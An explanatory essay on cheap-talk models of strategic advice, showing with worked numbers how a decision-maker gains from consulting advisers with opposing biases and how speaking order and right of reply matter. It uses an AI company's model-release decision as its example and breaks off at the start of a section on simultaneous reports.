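# Consulting Advisers with Opposing Biases before a Decision

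## What a single biased adviser leaves out

Decision-makers often depend on advisers who know more than they do and want something slightly different. For example, a treasury hears from the agency that will spend the budget, and a head office hears from the manager whose division will grow. Since the early 1980s, economists have used small mathematical models to work out how much of such an adviser's knowledge reaches the decision-maker. A common remedy is to consult a second adviser with the opposite bias, and its value depends on what information is lost when there is only one.

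Suppose the chief executive of an AI company must decide how widely to release a new model. She consults only the head of product, who knows the test results and the customers far better than she does. He wants the model to reach more people than she would choose if she knew what he knows.

The decision maker ("she") is called the receiver in much of the literature, and the adviser ("he") is called the expert or sender. The right decision depends on a fact called the state, which he knows and she does not. His bias is how far, and in which direction, the decision he wants differs from the one that is best for her in the same state. For example, a company might choose how widely to release a model on a scale from 0, which means withholding it, to 1, which means opening it to everyone without restriction. The state is the right point on this scale.

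The adviser's statements are cheap talk, meaning that he loses nothing by making them, the decision maker cannot check them, and they bind neither of them. Evidence she could check would change the problem considerably.

### The model

Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission*, and most later work has kept the form of their model. Their results hold for a broad class of preferences, but a simple special case is enough here. The state *s* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The adviser sees *s* and sends a message to the decision maker, who then picks a decision *y*. Her loss is (*y* − *s*)², so she wants *y* to equal *s*. The adviser's loss is (*y* − *s* − *b*)², where *b* is his bias, so he wants *y* to equal *s* + *b*.

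Because losses are squared, a miss of 0.2 produces four times the loss of a miss of 0.1. For the same reason, a decision maker who is unsure of the state does best to choose the average of the states she still thinks possible. The measure used throughout is her expected loss, which is the average squared distance between her decision and the right one.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither the adviser nor the decision-maker gains by changing what they say or do, given what the other does. Wolitzky (2024) breaks this into three conditions in *Lecture 4*, lecture notes for a graduate course at MIT. The adviser's message must be the best one for him, given how the decision-maker will respond to each message. Her decision must be the best one given her beliefs. And her beliefs must fit the way he actually speaks.

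Suppose the head of product has a mild bias of 1/12, or about 0.083. When the right point on the release scale is 0.40, he wants about 0.48.

### Why she cannot believe an exact number

If she took his number at face value and the state were 0.40, he would say 0.48 and get exactly what he wants. Expecting this, she would subtract 1/12 from whatever he told her. He would then add 2/12, she would subtract 2/12, and so on without end. No rule for correcting his figure can fix this, because if he can steer her to every point on the scale by what he says, he will steer her to a point 1/12 too high. Full revelation, an equilibrium in which the decision maker learns the state exactly, is therefore impossible here for any bias above zero.

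An adviser with a small enough bias will tell the truth when the scale has only a few steps. Wolitzky takes a case with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. If the decision maker believed every report, an adviser who saw state 0 would claim 1/4, since that would put the decision 1/16 away from the one he wants, while the truth would leave it 3/16 away. If the bias were below 1/8, half a step on this scale, he would tell the truth, because even the smallest possible lie, a full step, would carry the decision further past his wish than the truth would leave it short. On a continuous scale he can exaggerate by as little as he likes, so this reason for honesty disappears unless the messages themselves are coarse.

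### Where the interval breaks

Suppose the head of product can say only "low" or "high", and switches from "low" to "high" at state *t*. If the decision-maker hears "low", she knows the state lies between 0 and *t* and picks the midpoint, *t*/2. If she hears "high", she picks (1 + *t*)/2.

For this to be an equilibrium, an adviser who sees exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two decisions. If he strictly preferred the higher one, he would also say "high" at states a little below *t*, and the meaning of the words would shift. His wish at that state, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two decisions:

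*t* + *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of *b* = 1/12, the adviser says "low" when the state is below 1/3 and "high" when it is above. The decision-maker chooses 1/6 on "low" and 2/3 on "high". At a state of 1/3 the adviser wants 5/12, which is exactly 1/4 away from either choice. At 0.30 he wants 0.38, which is closer to 1/6 than to 2/3, so he truthfully says "low". He would like to raise her choice a little, but saying "high" would raise it by half the scale.

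If the adviser says "broad release" whenever the state lies above 1/3, the decision-maker learns only that it lies above 1/3. She would learn the same if he said "0.8" or gave a twenty-minute presentation in all those cases.

How much has she lost? If all she knows is that the state lies in an interval of length *L*, her average squared error is *L*²/12. The lower interval has length 1/3 and the state falls in it a third of the time; the upper one has length 2/3 and covers the rest. Her expected loss comes to

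⅓ × (1/9)/12 + ⅔ × (4/9)/12 = 1/36, or about 0.028.

With no advice, she would choose 1/2 and expect to lose 1/12, about 0.083. A mildly biased adviser thus removes two thirds of this expected loss.

That remaining third is spread very unevenly. The chief executive's expected loss is about 0.009 when the head of product says "low" and 0.037, four times as much, when he says "high". An adviser who leans towards release is fairly precise when he recommends caution, because he has little reason to say it falsely. But he says "high" for everything from a fairly tight release to a completely open one. A chief executive who hears only from product therefore cannot distinguish among the states in which the company releases most.

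### Larger and smaller biases

An adviser with a small enough bias can credibly name more than two intervals. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, restate the pattern for any number of intervals, with each one 4*b* longer than the one before it. The lengths must add up to 1 and the shortest must be longer than zero, so *n* intervals can exist only if *b* is below 1/(2*n*(*n* − 1)). The limit is 1/4 for two intervals, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. In the running example, the head of product's bias is exactly at the limit for three intervals. If he were slightly less biased, he could credibly name a third, very short interval at the bottom of the scale.

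With *n* intervals, the expected loss is 1/(12*n*²) + *b*²(*n*² − 1)/3. The table gives this loss for the largest number of intervals that each bias allows.

| Bias | Intervals | Length of the longest interval | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | state fully revealed | – | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.013 |
| 1/12 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.028 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.061 |
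| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

The loss of information grows quickly as the adviser's bias rises from zero. An adviser who wants a decision only one hundredth of the scale higher than the decision-maker does will still give the same advice for every value in the top quarter of the scale.

The adviser conveys nothing once his bias reaches 1/4, because the break point, ½ − 2*b*, falls to zero there. He has most reason to admit to a low state when the state is 0. With a bias of 1/4 he then wants a decision of 1/4, which is as close to the 1/2 she would choose knowing nothing as it is to 0. With any larger bias he prefers 1/2, so there is no state at which he would willingly report a low state, and "low" loses its meaning. He still wants less release for a dangerous model than for a harmless one, but she learns nothing about the state from him.

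An adviser's bias can also change with circumstances. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who advises headquarters on capacity for a new product line and who gains from running a larger division. An optimistic demand forecast widens the gap between the capacity she wants and the capacity headquarters wants, so her account of local conditions becomes less believable. In their main worked case, a study that fully disclosed demand would leave her able to make five distinctions after weak news and none after strong news. A head of product whose bias grows with the size of the market would lose credibility in the same way.

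Sobel and Crawford proved that informative advice can only take the form of intervals, as assumed above. If the adviser prefers the higher of two decisions at some state, he also prefers it at every higher state, so the states that lead to any one decision form an unbroken stretch. In the uniform case, neighbouring decisions must also lie more than 2*b* apart, so only finitely many fit on the scale. The theorem that such equilibria exist still holds, but its original proof contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) demonstrated with a counterexample and corrected.

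### Advice that nobody listens to

There is always another equilibrium, even when the bias is zero. If the chief executive ignores whatever the head of product says, he has no reason to let his advice depend on the state, and she is right to ignore advice that doesn't depend on it. Game theorists call this babbling. Her expected loss is 1/12, the same as if she had not consulted him.

Most authors set babbling aside and assume the equilibrium with the most intervals, which is reasonable because both parties prefer it. Averaged over all states, the adviser's expected loss equals the decision maker's plus *b*², so her uncertainty about the state hurts him as much as it hurts her. The head of product expects to lose 5/144, about 0.035, in the two-interval equilibrium. If she always learned the truth, he would lose only 1/144, about 0.007. He would therefore gladly commit to honest reporting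 before seeing the test results, but she knows he will want to shade them once he has seen them.

Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel proposed a more formal test in 2008. An equilibrium fails if an adviser who sees state 0 would want to prove the state, supposing he could. Under babbling the decision is 1/2 and the head of product wants 1/12, so he would prove the state to bring the decision down to 0. With two intervals the decision is 1/6, which is as far from 1/12 as 0 is, so he would gain nothing from proof. The test thus favours the informative equilibrium, but Jain and Roy, who rely on this selection, concede that babbling cannot be ruled out and that their own results would not hold under it. A leader with a reputation for not listening may well be stuck in the babbling equilibrium even with an adviser whose interests are close to her own.

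Real advisers seem to reveal more than the model predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) reviews laboratory experiments in which people reveal less as interests diverge, but often more than the most informative equilibrium permits. The paper also reports an experiment in which eight language models acted as advisers, each told the state, its bias and the payoff rule. The models mostly announced the state plus their bias, so a listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the state. At a bias of 0.12, their messages removed about 82 percent of the uncertainty about the state, by the paper's measure, compared with 18 percent in equilibrium. However, the models' only stake was a payoff described in a prompt, and some could name the correct equilibrium intervals most of the time once they were told how many to expect. It is probably safer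 to assume that an executive whose bonus and standing depend on launches will advise strategically.

### Rules she cannot promise to keep

These results also depend heavily on the assumption that the decision maker cannot commit in advance to a rule that ties her decision to what she hears. Wolitzky notes that this assumption separates cheap talk from delegation, and that more outcomes become possible when the decision maker can commit.

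The chief executive would gain a lot if she could bind herself to adopt whatever the head of product proposes, up to a cap of 11/12. He would propose *s* + 1/12 until he hit the cap. She would accept a small, constant overshoot, and her expected loss would be 1/162, about 0.006, less than a quarter of what it is under cheap talk. But when he proposes 0.60, she can tell that the right point is 0.52. If nothing holds her to the promise, she will choose 0.52. He will foresee that, and they will be back to "low" and "high". The assumption that she cannot bind herself suits any leader who can overrule her own policy the day after announcing it.

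### Adding a second adviser

In *Cheap Talk*, their entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Krishna and Morgan (2018) list three ways to get more information from a biased expert: talk with him at greater length, write a contract with him, or ask additional experts. They had modelled the case of two experts in 2001.

Now the chief executive also hears from the head of safety, who wants the model held 1/12 below the right point, so his bias is −1/12. Two advisers have opposing biases, as these two do, if they want to move the decision in opposite directions, and like biases if they want to move it in the same direction. Both advisers know the state exactly, and everyone knows both biases. There is still no penalty for a false report, and the chief executive still cannot commit to a rule. Because both advisers know the same fact, she would know from contradictory reports that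 at least one of them is misreporting, but not which one.

Consulted alone, the head of safety would be the mirror image of the head of product. His break would come at 2/3, and he would be precise about high states and vague about low ones. If both advisers reported as they would alone, the decision-maker would know which third of the scale the state lies in, and her expected loss would be 1/108, about 0.009.

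An adviser's report can change when a second adviser is also speaking. Suppose that both speak at once and the state is 0.30. The head of safety truthfully says that it is below 2/3. The head of product wants a decision of 0.38. When he was the only adviser, "low" led to a decision of 1/6 and "high" to 2/3, and he truthfully said "low" because 2/3 was too far from what he wanted. Now that the head of safety's report rules out the top third, "high" leads only to 1/2, the middle of the central third. That is closer to 0.38 than 1/6 is, so he says "high". He would do the same at every state between 1/4 and 1/3. Whether a second adviser recovers what the first conceals therefore depends on what each chooses to say once he knows that the other is speaking too.

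## Choosing the second adviser

When two advisers know about each other, the value of the second depends mainly on the direction of his bias. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) proved that a decision maker never gains from consulting two advisers with like biases instead of only the less biased one. She does gain from consulting two with opposing biases, unless both hold extreme positions.

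In Krishna and Morgan's model, the advisers speak once each, in turn and in public, so the second has already heard the first. A right of reply, or simultaneous reports, would change the results. Both advisers know the state exactly, so the second brings no new information and can help only by changing what the first says. In the working paper behind the article, Krishna and Morgan (1999) point out that the second adviser would have no value if the first told the truth. Real advisers often know different things, which is a separate reason to hear several of them, but Krishna and Morgan deliberately leave this out of the model.

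### Two advisers who lean the same way

Krishna and Morgan illustrate like biases with two advisers whose biases are 1/40 and 1/9. Suppose the first is the company's chief engineer, who wants a slightly wider release than the chief executive does, and the second is its head of sales, who wants a much wider one.

When each is consulted alone, the chief engineer can credibly distinguish four intervals and the head of sales can distinguish two. If neither knew the other was being consulted, the chief executive could combine the break points from both reports and do slightly better than with the engineer alone. When they do know, the best equilibrium in which both messages affect her decision gives her about three times the loss she would have from consulting only the engineer.

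| Who advises | Break points | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chief engineer alone | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.0083 |
| Head of sales alone | 0.28 | 0.0332 |
| Both, neither aware of the other | 0.10, 0.28, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.0081 |
| Both, aware of each other, both messages matter | 0.01, 0.13, 0.34 | 0.0247 |

To see why the overlaid break points fail, suppose the state is 0.20 and the engineer has truthfully placed it between 0.10 and 0.30. The head of sales can say "low", which leads to a decision of 0.19, or "high", which leads to 0.29. He wants 0.31, so he says "high". He would say "high" at every state in that interval above 0.13, so she can no longer infer from it that the state is above 0.28.

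The engineer also has a new reason to exaggerate. When the state is 0.097, he wants a decision of 0.122. When he was the only adviser, telling the truth led to a decision of 0.05 and the next claim up led to 0.20, so the truth got him slightly closer to what he wanted. With the head of sales splitting the second interval, the next claim up leads to 0.19, which is closer to 0.122 than 0.05 is, so he exaggerates.

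In the best equilibrium in which both messages matter, the engineer sets the two lower dividing lines and the head of sales sets the top one. The head of sales will separate two neighbouring intervals only where the upper one is longer than the lower by four times his bias, or 4/9 of the scale. He therefore sets his line at 0.34, whereas the engineer alone would have set the top line at 0.60.

This moves the engineer's lines down as well. The interval just below the top line now leads to a decision of 0.23 instead of 0.45. Falsely claiming that interval therefore raises the decision by less, so the engineer is tempted to claim it at lower states than before. His lines move from 0.30 to 0.13 and from 0.10 to 0.01. The chief executive gets fine detail about the bottom eighth of the scale but none about the top two thirds. Krishna and Morgan compare this to Gresham's law, the maxim that bad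 money drives out good.

She can avoid the damage by ignoring the head of sales, and they show that in general she can't do better than that. If both advisers preferred the higher decision at the break between two intervals, whoever spoke first could claim the upper interval at states just below the break, and the other would go along. So the less biased adviser must be willing to stay with the lower decision there, and he is willing only if the upper interval is longer than the lower one by at least four times his bias. When he advises alone, each interval is longer than the last by exactly that amount. Adding a second adviser with a larger bias can make the lengths more unequal, which raises the expected loss, but it can't make them more equal.

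It makes no difference how much larger the larger bias is. Even the head of sales would agree to stay out of the room if someone asked him before he had seen the state. His expected loss rises and falls with the chief executive's, so he too expects to do better when she hears only the engineer.

The head of sales can punish the engineer for understating, but the engineer is mainly tempted to overstate, and the head of sales has no reason to object to that. In one of the equilibria that Krishna and Morgan construct, if the engineer names the lowest interval when the state is a little above it, the head of sales objects and pushes the decision well past what the engineer wants. But suppose the chief executive planned to adopt the lower of their two figures. If the engineer exaggerated by a hundredth, the head of sales would repeat the exaggerated figure, because he wants even more.

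The proof covers only equilibria in which a higher state never leads to a lower decision, but with two advisers there are others. For biases of 11/160 and 3/20, Krishna and Morgan describe an equilibrium in which the decision drops from 0.19 to about 0.15 as the state rises past 0.28. The decision maker and both advisers would prefer 0.19 to 0.15 there, but if the less biased adviser suggested 0.19, the other would push the decision up to 0.67. The decision maker's expected loss in this equilibrium is about 0.027, still higher than the 0.022 she would get from consulting the less biased adviser alone.

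### Two advisers who lean opposite ways

The head of product, with a bias of 1/12, and the head of safety, with a bias of −1/12, would each affect where the other draws a break. If both started from the breaks they would draw alone, the head of product would lower his from 1/3 to 1/4 once he knew that the head of safety was also advising.

The chief executive would notice that "low" now means a state below 1/4, and would respond to it with a decision of 1/8 instead of 1/6. That makes "low" less attractive to the head of product, so he would switch at about 0.23, and she would adjust again. The adjustments get smaller, and his break settles at 2/9. By the same process, the head of safety's break moves up from 2/3 to 7/9.

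The three decisions are then 1/9, 1/2 and 8/9. At a state of 2/9 the head of product wants 11/36, which is halfway between 1/9 and 1/2, so he is indifferent there, as an equilibrium requires. The head of safety is indifferent in the same way at 7/9. The chief executive's expected loss is

[2 × (2/9)³ + (5/9)³] / 12, or about 0.016.

This compares with 0.028 with either adviser alone and 0.009 if neither had known about the other. Because the advisers know about each other, she loses more than a third but less than half of what the second adviser could have added.

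A second adviser helps because each adviser limits how far the other can exaggerate. When the head of product advised alone, his "high" could mean anything from 1/3 to 1. Now the head of safety supports a wide release when the state is above 7/9, and she can believe him because he leans towards caution. If he doesn't support it, the head of product can achieve a decision of at most 1/2 by saying "high". Similarly, the head of product admits when the state is below 2/9, which limits how far the head of safety can exaggerate. The longest interval in which she can't tell one state from another shrinks from 2/3 of the scale to 5/9. An interval's contribution to the expected loss grows with the cube of its length, so the loss from the longest interval falls proportionally more than its length.

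With like biases, each interval had to be longer than the one below it, but opposing biases remove that requirement. At any break between intervals, the head of safety must be willing to accept the lower decision and the head of product the higher one. Both will be if neighbouring intervals differ in length by no more than 1/3. The intervals can therefore be equal and arbitrarily short, which allows an equilibrium in which the chief executive learns the exact state over most of the scale.

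### The self-serving test

Suppose that the head of safety speaks first and names an exact point on the release scale. The head of product then either agrees or proposes a higher point. If he agrees, the chief executive adopts the head of safety's point. If he proposes a higher one, she asks whether he would gain from the change if the head of safety had told the truth. If he would, the proposal is self-serving, and she ignores it and adopts the head of safety's point. Otherwise, she takes the proposal as a sign that the head of safety's point is false and adopts the higher one.

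Take a model for which the right point is 0.50. The head of safety wants 0.417 and the head of product wants 0.583.

Suppose the head of safety tells the truth and says 0.50. The head of product wants 0.583, so he would prefer any decision between 0.50 and 0.667 to 0.50. The chief executive ignores proposals in that range. The lowest proposal above 0.50 that the chief executive accepts is 0.667, which is as far from 0.583 as 0.50 is. The head of product gains nothing by proposing it, so he agrees with the head of safety, and the decision is 0.50.

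Now suppose the head of safety says 0.40 to pull the decision down. If 0.40 were the right point, the head of product would want 0.483 and would gain from anything between 0.40 and 0.567. But the right point is 0.50, so he wants 0.583 and proposes it. The chief executive accepts this proposal because the head of product would have had no reason to make it if 0.40 were right: 0.583 would have been 0.10 above the point he wanted, while 0.40 would have been only 0.083 below it. The head of safety wanted 0.417, so the decision is 0.167 away from his preferred point. If he had told the truth, it would have been only 0.083 away.

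A smaller lie leaves the head of safety even worse off. If he says 0.49, the lowest proposal that passes is 0.657. The head of product prefers this to 0.49, because it is 0.073 above the level he wants, while 0.49 is 0.093 below it. So he proposes 0.657, and she adopts it. Overstating would also move the decision away from what the head of safety wants, so he does best by telling the truth.

The test stops working near the top of the scale. A proposal can pass only if it is at least twice the head of product's bias above the head of safety's figure. If that figure is above 1 − 2*b*, which is 5/6 here, the proposal would have to be above 1, and no state could justify such a decision. If the head of product couldn't make a proposal that passes, the head of safety would shade his figures again. In equilibrium, the chief executive therefore takes any figure above 5/6 to mean only that the state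 is in the top sixth, and she chooses the midpoint, 11/12. The head of safety can't do better by naming a lower figure. At a state of 0.90 he might say 0.80, but the head of product would propose 0.983, which passes and is further from what the head of safety wants than 11/12 is.

The chief executive thus learns every state below 5/6 exactly. Her only errors come from the top sixth, and her expected loss is

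(1/6)³ / 12 = 1/2592, or about 0.0004.

This is about one seventieth of her loss with either adviser alone. It is also far less than the loss of 0.006 she would have if she adopted the head of product's proposals up to a cap. Here she does not need to bind herself, because she would choose to follow the advice anyway, given her beliefs.

In general, the expected loss is (2*b*)³/12, where *b* is the bias of the adviser who speaks second. The size of the first adviser's bias does not affect the loss, as long as it is in the opposite direction.

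| Bias of the adviser who speaks second | States she learns exactly | Expected loss, this adviser alone | Expected loss, opposed adviser speaking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | below 0.92 | 0.013 | 0.00004 |
| 1/12 | below 0.83 | 0.028 | 0.0004 |
| 0.20 | below 0.60 | 0.061 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | below 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 | below 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| 0.40 | below 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
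| 0.50 or more | none | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Krishna and Morgan use this construction to show that adding an adviser with the opposite bias can improve on consulting any single adviser whose bias is below 1/2. The point 1 − 2*b* always lies above the last break that the first adviser could credibly draw alone, so the decision maker keeps every distinction he would have made and gains many more below 1 − 2*b*. Both advisers expect to gain too, because each one's expected loss rises and falls with the decision maker's, which is also why the head of sales would have preferred to stay out of the room.

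The better second adviser can be someone who would be useless alone. Krishna and Morgan write that with opposing biases "even bad advice can enhance good advice". Suppose the chief executive already hears the head of product and can add either the chief engineer, whose bias is only 1/40 and who leans the same way as the head of product, or a head of safety who would like to withhold every model. If she adds the engineer, the best she can do is listen to him and ignore the head of product, for a loss of 0.0083. The head of safety would be useless as her only adviser, but if he speaks before the head of product, her loss can fall to 0.0004.

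They expect the construction to work with larger groups of advisers, with the least biased adviser determining how much of the scale the decision-maker learns, as long as he does not speak first. They did not establish whether adding a third or fourth adviser could improve on the result with two.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about what the chief executive believes when her advisers disagree. On hearing 0.40 and then 0.583, she might reason that the head of product always asks for 1/12 too much, and settle on 0.50. The head of safety would then have lost nothing by lying. The definition of equilibrium does not require her to take 0.583 at face value. It only allows her to, because the advisers never disagree when both follow their strategies, so she has no record of disagreements against which to check her beliefs.

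Krishna and Morgan suggest thinking of the decision maker as choosing a language. She announces what each pair of messages will mean to her, and those meanings must prove correct for the pairs the advisers actually send. A chief executive who wanted to benefit from the test would presumably have to announce it in advance and convince both advisers that she would not second-guess a proposal that passed.

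### Extremists

The last row of the table shows the limit of the method. An extremist is an adviser who, whatever the state, prefers the furthest available decision on his side to the right one. On the release scale, a head of product is an extremist if his bias is 1/2 or more. Even when the right decision is to withhold a model, he would rather open it to everyone, or is at best indifferent between the two. In at least some of those cases, a moderate would rather withhold the model than open it to everyone, though he would most like something in between.

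If both advisers are extremists, the decision maker learns nothing from them. To keep the head of safety honest, she needs a counterproposal that the head of product would make if the head of safety lied but not if he told the truth. An extremist head of product has no such counterproposal, because he prefers any higher decision to the right one, all the way to the top of the scale. If she is willing to act on his objections, he will object to the truth as readily as to a lie, and if she isn't, the head of safety can understate freely.

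Coarser reports don't help either. An adviser is indifferent at the break between two neighbouring intervals only if their lengths differ by four times his bias. For an extremist, that difference is at least twice the length of the whole scale, so no two intervals on the scale can satisfy the condition.

Krishna and Morgan named this the crossfire effect after *Crossfire*, an American television programme that regularly set a committed right-winger against a committed left-winger. They called its debates "singularly uninformative". A chief executive who picks the most passionate advocate on each side, hoping for a thorough debate, may get the same result.

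One extremist is less of a problem than two. In another of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the first speaker has a bias of −1/2 and the second a bias of 1/3. Neither would reveal anything to the decision maker if she consulted him alone. Together they let her learn every state below 1/3, and her expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.025. But if the moderate speaks first, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which she learns nothing.

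A decision maker rarely knows an adviser's bias as a number, but she can try to find out which side of this line he is on by asking whether any finding would make him argue against his own side. The head of product might name a test result that would make him prefer withholding the model to releasing it without restriction. The head of safety might name a record of clean tests after which he would prefer a fully open release to none. If neither can name such a finding, hearing them both is unlikely to tell her anything about the state. If only one can, his objections are the ones she can use.

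Their answers to this question are cheap talk too, since an extremist has reason to claim that he is open to persuasion. An adviser's past actions are better evidence. A head of product who once asked to delay a launch, even though the delay hurt him, has shown that his preferences depend on the facts. An adviser whose pay and standing rise with every launch, whatever happens afterwards, is probably close to an extremist even if he sounds reasonable.

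The question also doesn't measure how moderate an adviser is. An adviser with a bias of 0.40 would qualify as a moderate, yet he would reveal only the bottom fifth of the scale.

Consulting a second adviser can do more harm than good if the decision maker mistakes an extremist for a moderate. Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, studied two partially informed advisers. Each may be moderately or extremely biased, and only he knows which. If the decision maker is worried enough about acting on an extremist's advice, she may do better to consult only one adviser.

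### Why the best equilibrium may not happen

All of these comparisons are between the best equilibria that Krishna and Morgan found for two advisers and the best equilibrium for one. Real people may not reach these equilibria. With the same two advisers, whose biases are 1/12 and −1/12, the chief executive's expected loss could be 0.0004, 0.016, 0.028 or 0.083, depending entirely on how the three of them expect one another to speak and listen.

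The higher figures remain possible because babbling is always an equilibrium, for one adviser or for both. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) points out that any outcome possible with one adviser is therefore also possible with two, since the second may babble. So no result in favour of a second adviser can hold in every equilibrium of a cheap-talk model. Anyone claiming that two advisers are better than one has to compare whole sets of equilibria, or assume that people will settle on an informative equilibrium.

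An expert and a decision-maker may find it hard to leave a bad equilibrium, because neither can move to more informative communication alone. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), which compares asking an expert for advice with letting him decide, describes outcomes between useful advice and babbling, including equilibria with a limited vocabulary, in which the expert only ever recommends some of the available options.

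*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* reports a laboratory test of two models, one by Krishna and Morgan and an earlier one by Gilligan and Krehbiel, in which two committee members with opposing biases advise a legislature. The test was run because theory alone cannot settle some of the key predictions, which depend on which equilibrium the participants select.

A second experiment gives little support to the idea that people find the best one. In *The limited value of a second opinion*, Minozzi and Woon (2019) had participants give cheap-talk advice in turn, and varied the number of advisers and the size and direction of their biases. Decision makers did no better with two advisers than with one, whether the advisers' biases were similar or opposing. They extracted about the same amount of information in every case, and more than the theory predicted.

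Minozzi and Woon's explanation is that advisers exaggerated in the direction of their bias and decision makers learned to correct for it. The language models in the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues behaved in much the same way. If a decision maker can correct one adviser's report, the second adviser adds little. We cannot tell from the experiment whether the participants would have done better if someone had first explained the self-serving test to them.

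## Deciding who speaks first and who may reply

A decision maker who cannot choose her advisers can usually still choose how to hear them. She can hear each once in turn, do the same but let the first reply to the second, or collect both reports at the same time. Suppose she is a chief executive advised by the head of product and the head of safety, whose biases are 1/12 and −1/12. Hearing each once in turn always leaves her unable to tell some states on the release scale apart. The other two procedures can in principle reveal every state, but they depend more heavily on how she reacts when the advisers disagree.

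### Speaking in turn

Krishna and Morgan prove that two biased advisers who each speak once, in turn, can never reveal every state. To see why, suppose the head of safety speaks first, the head of product answers, and the chief executive always chooses the right point.

When the state is 0.90, the head of product wants 0.983 but settles for 0.90. The head of product would prefer any decision between 0.90 and 1.067, so no answer to the statement that the head of safety makes at 0.90 can lead to one. Since the scale ends at 1, no answer can raise the decision above 0.90. Now suppose the state is 0.95, but the head of safety makes the statement he would make at 0.90. The head of product would like to raise the decision but cannot. The head of safety wants 0.867, so he prefers the resulting decision of 0.90 to the 0.95 that would follow from the truth.

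This problem arises only near the end of the scale towards which the second speaker leans, because that is where he runs out of room to object. The speaking order therefore determines which end is not fully revealed. When safety speaks first and product second, the self-serving test reveals every state up to 5/6. Krishna and Morgan do not separately state a result for the reverse order, but their model is symmetric, so the states below 1/6 should then be the ones not fully revealed.

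The expected loss is 1/2592 in both orders, but the errors differ. If safety speaks first, a model that the company should open to everyone gets a release of 11/12. If product speaks first, a model that it should withhold gets a release of 1/12, the same release as a model fit for a limited trial. Squared distance treats these two errors as equally bad. A chief executive who is more worried about the second error should hear safety first. This gives product the last word, but the second speaker mainly serves to keep the first one honest.

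The sizes of the biases matter too, because the width of the blur is twice the size of the second speaker's bias. Suppose the head of safety has a bias of −0.04 and the head of product has a bias of 0.20. If the head of product speaks second, the top 40 percent of the scale is blurred. If the head of safety does instead, the blur covers only the bottom 8 percent, and the expected loss is 125 times smaller. The chief executive would have to weigh a small blur among the most dangerous models against a large one among the safest.

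Order matters most when one adviser is an extremist. In Krishna and Morgan's example with biases of −1/2 and 1/3, the decision maker learned every state below 1/3 when the moderate spoke second and nothing when he spoke first. Suppose the moderate is the head of product, the extremist is the head of safety, and the head of product speaks first. The head of product will overstate unless the head of safety has a reply that he would give to an overstatement but not to the truth. The head of safety prefers every lower decision to the right one, whatever the state, so he would give any reply that lowers the decision even when the head of product has told the truth. The chief executive therefore has to ignore him. That leaves her with only the head of product, and an adviser with a bias of 1/3 conveys nothing alone.

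If the extremist, here the head of safety, speaks first, the more moderate head of product can check him. The head of product gains from objecting to a true figure only if his own proposal is less than 2/3 above it. When the figure is below 1/3, the scale has room for a proposal at least 2/3 higher, which he would make only if the head of safety had understated. The head of safety's readiness to understate at every opportunity doesn't matter, because each attempt would push the decision up.

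### Allowing a reply

If the first speaker may answer the second, full revelation becomes possible. Krishna and Morgan prove this for two advisers with opposing biases whose sizes add up to at most 1/2. Their proof combines the two orders of speaking. Hearing safety first reveals everything below 5/6, and hearing product first reveals everything above 1/6. The chief executive can therefore choose any dividing line between those two points, such as 1/2, and rely on the first order below it and the second above it.

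In one possible hearing on the release scale, the head of safety speaks first. If the state is below 1/2, he names the exact point, the head of product agrees or objects, and the hearing ends. If the state is 1/2 or more, he says only that it is high. The head of product then names the point, and the head of safety may propose a lower one. The chief executive adopts the lower point only if it passes the self-serving test.

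Suppose the right point for a model is 0.95, which falls in the blurred sixth when the head of safety speaks first and nobody replies. The head of safety says "high", and the head of product should then say 0.95. If the head of product says 1 instead, the head of safety can propose 0.833, which passes the test and is closer to the head of safety's preferred 0.867, so the head of product would have done better by telling the truth. At the bottom of the scale, the head of safety names the figure and the head of product has room above it to object. With this division of labour, neither adviser names a figure so close to the end of the scale that the other has no room to correct it.

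The first speaker has to be honest too. If the state is 0.70 and the head of safety names 0.45, as if the state were low, the head of product proposes 0.783, which passes.

The opposite lie is harder to prevent. Suppose the state is 0.15 and the head of safety wants 0.067. If he calls the state high and the rest runs like an ordinary hearing with product first, the decision will be 1/12, because that order leaves the chief executive unable to distinguish states in the bottom sixth. He would prefer that to 0.15. One remedy is to let the head of product answer that the state is not high and name any point between 1/6 and 1/2, which the chief executive then adopts without hearing safety again. At 0.15 the head of product would name 0.233, which is worse for the head of safety than the 0.15 he would have got by telling the truth. When the state really is high, the head of product wants a decision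 above 1/2, so he would not use this option.

If the sizes of the two biases add up to more than 1/2, the ranges of states revealed by the two speaking orders no longer overlap. With biases of −0.40 for the safety adviser and 0.20 for the product adviser, hearing safety first reveals states below 0.60 and hearing product first reveals states above 0.80, so neither order reveals the states in between.

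The right of reply in this procedure is narrower than in an ordinary debate. The head of safety's second turn counts only if he declined to name a figure in his first. If the chief executive let the head of safety name 0.40 when the state is 0.50 and then explain away the head of product's objection, the objection would no longer deter him from understating.

When both advisers lean the same way, replies do not produce full revelation, however long the discussion lasts. The head of sales does not want to bring the chief engineer's exaggerated figure back down. He could in principle punish the engineer by pushing the decision so high that even the engineer regretted it, but to deter exaggeration he would have to do this when the engineer's claim is too high and not when it is true. The higher the state, the more the head of sales wants a high decision, so he would be even readier to push when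 the claim is true.

### Reporting at the same time

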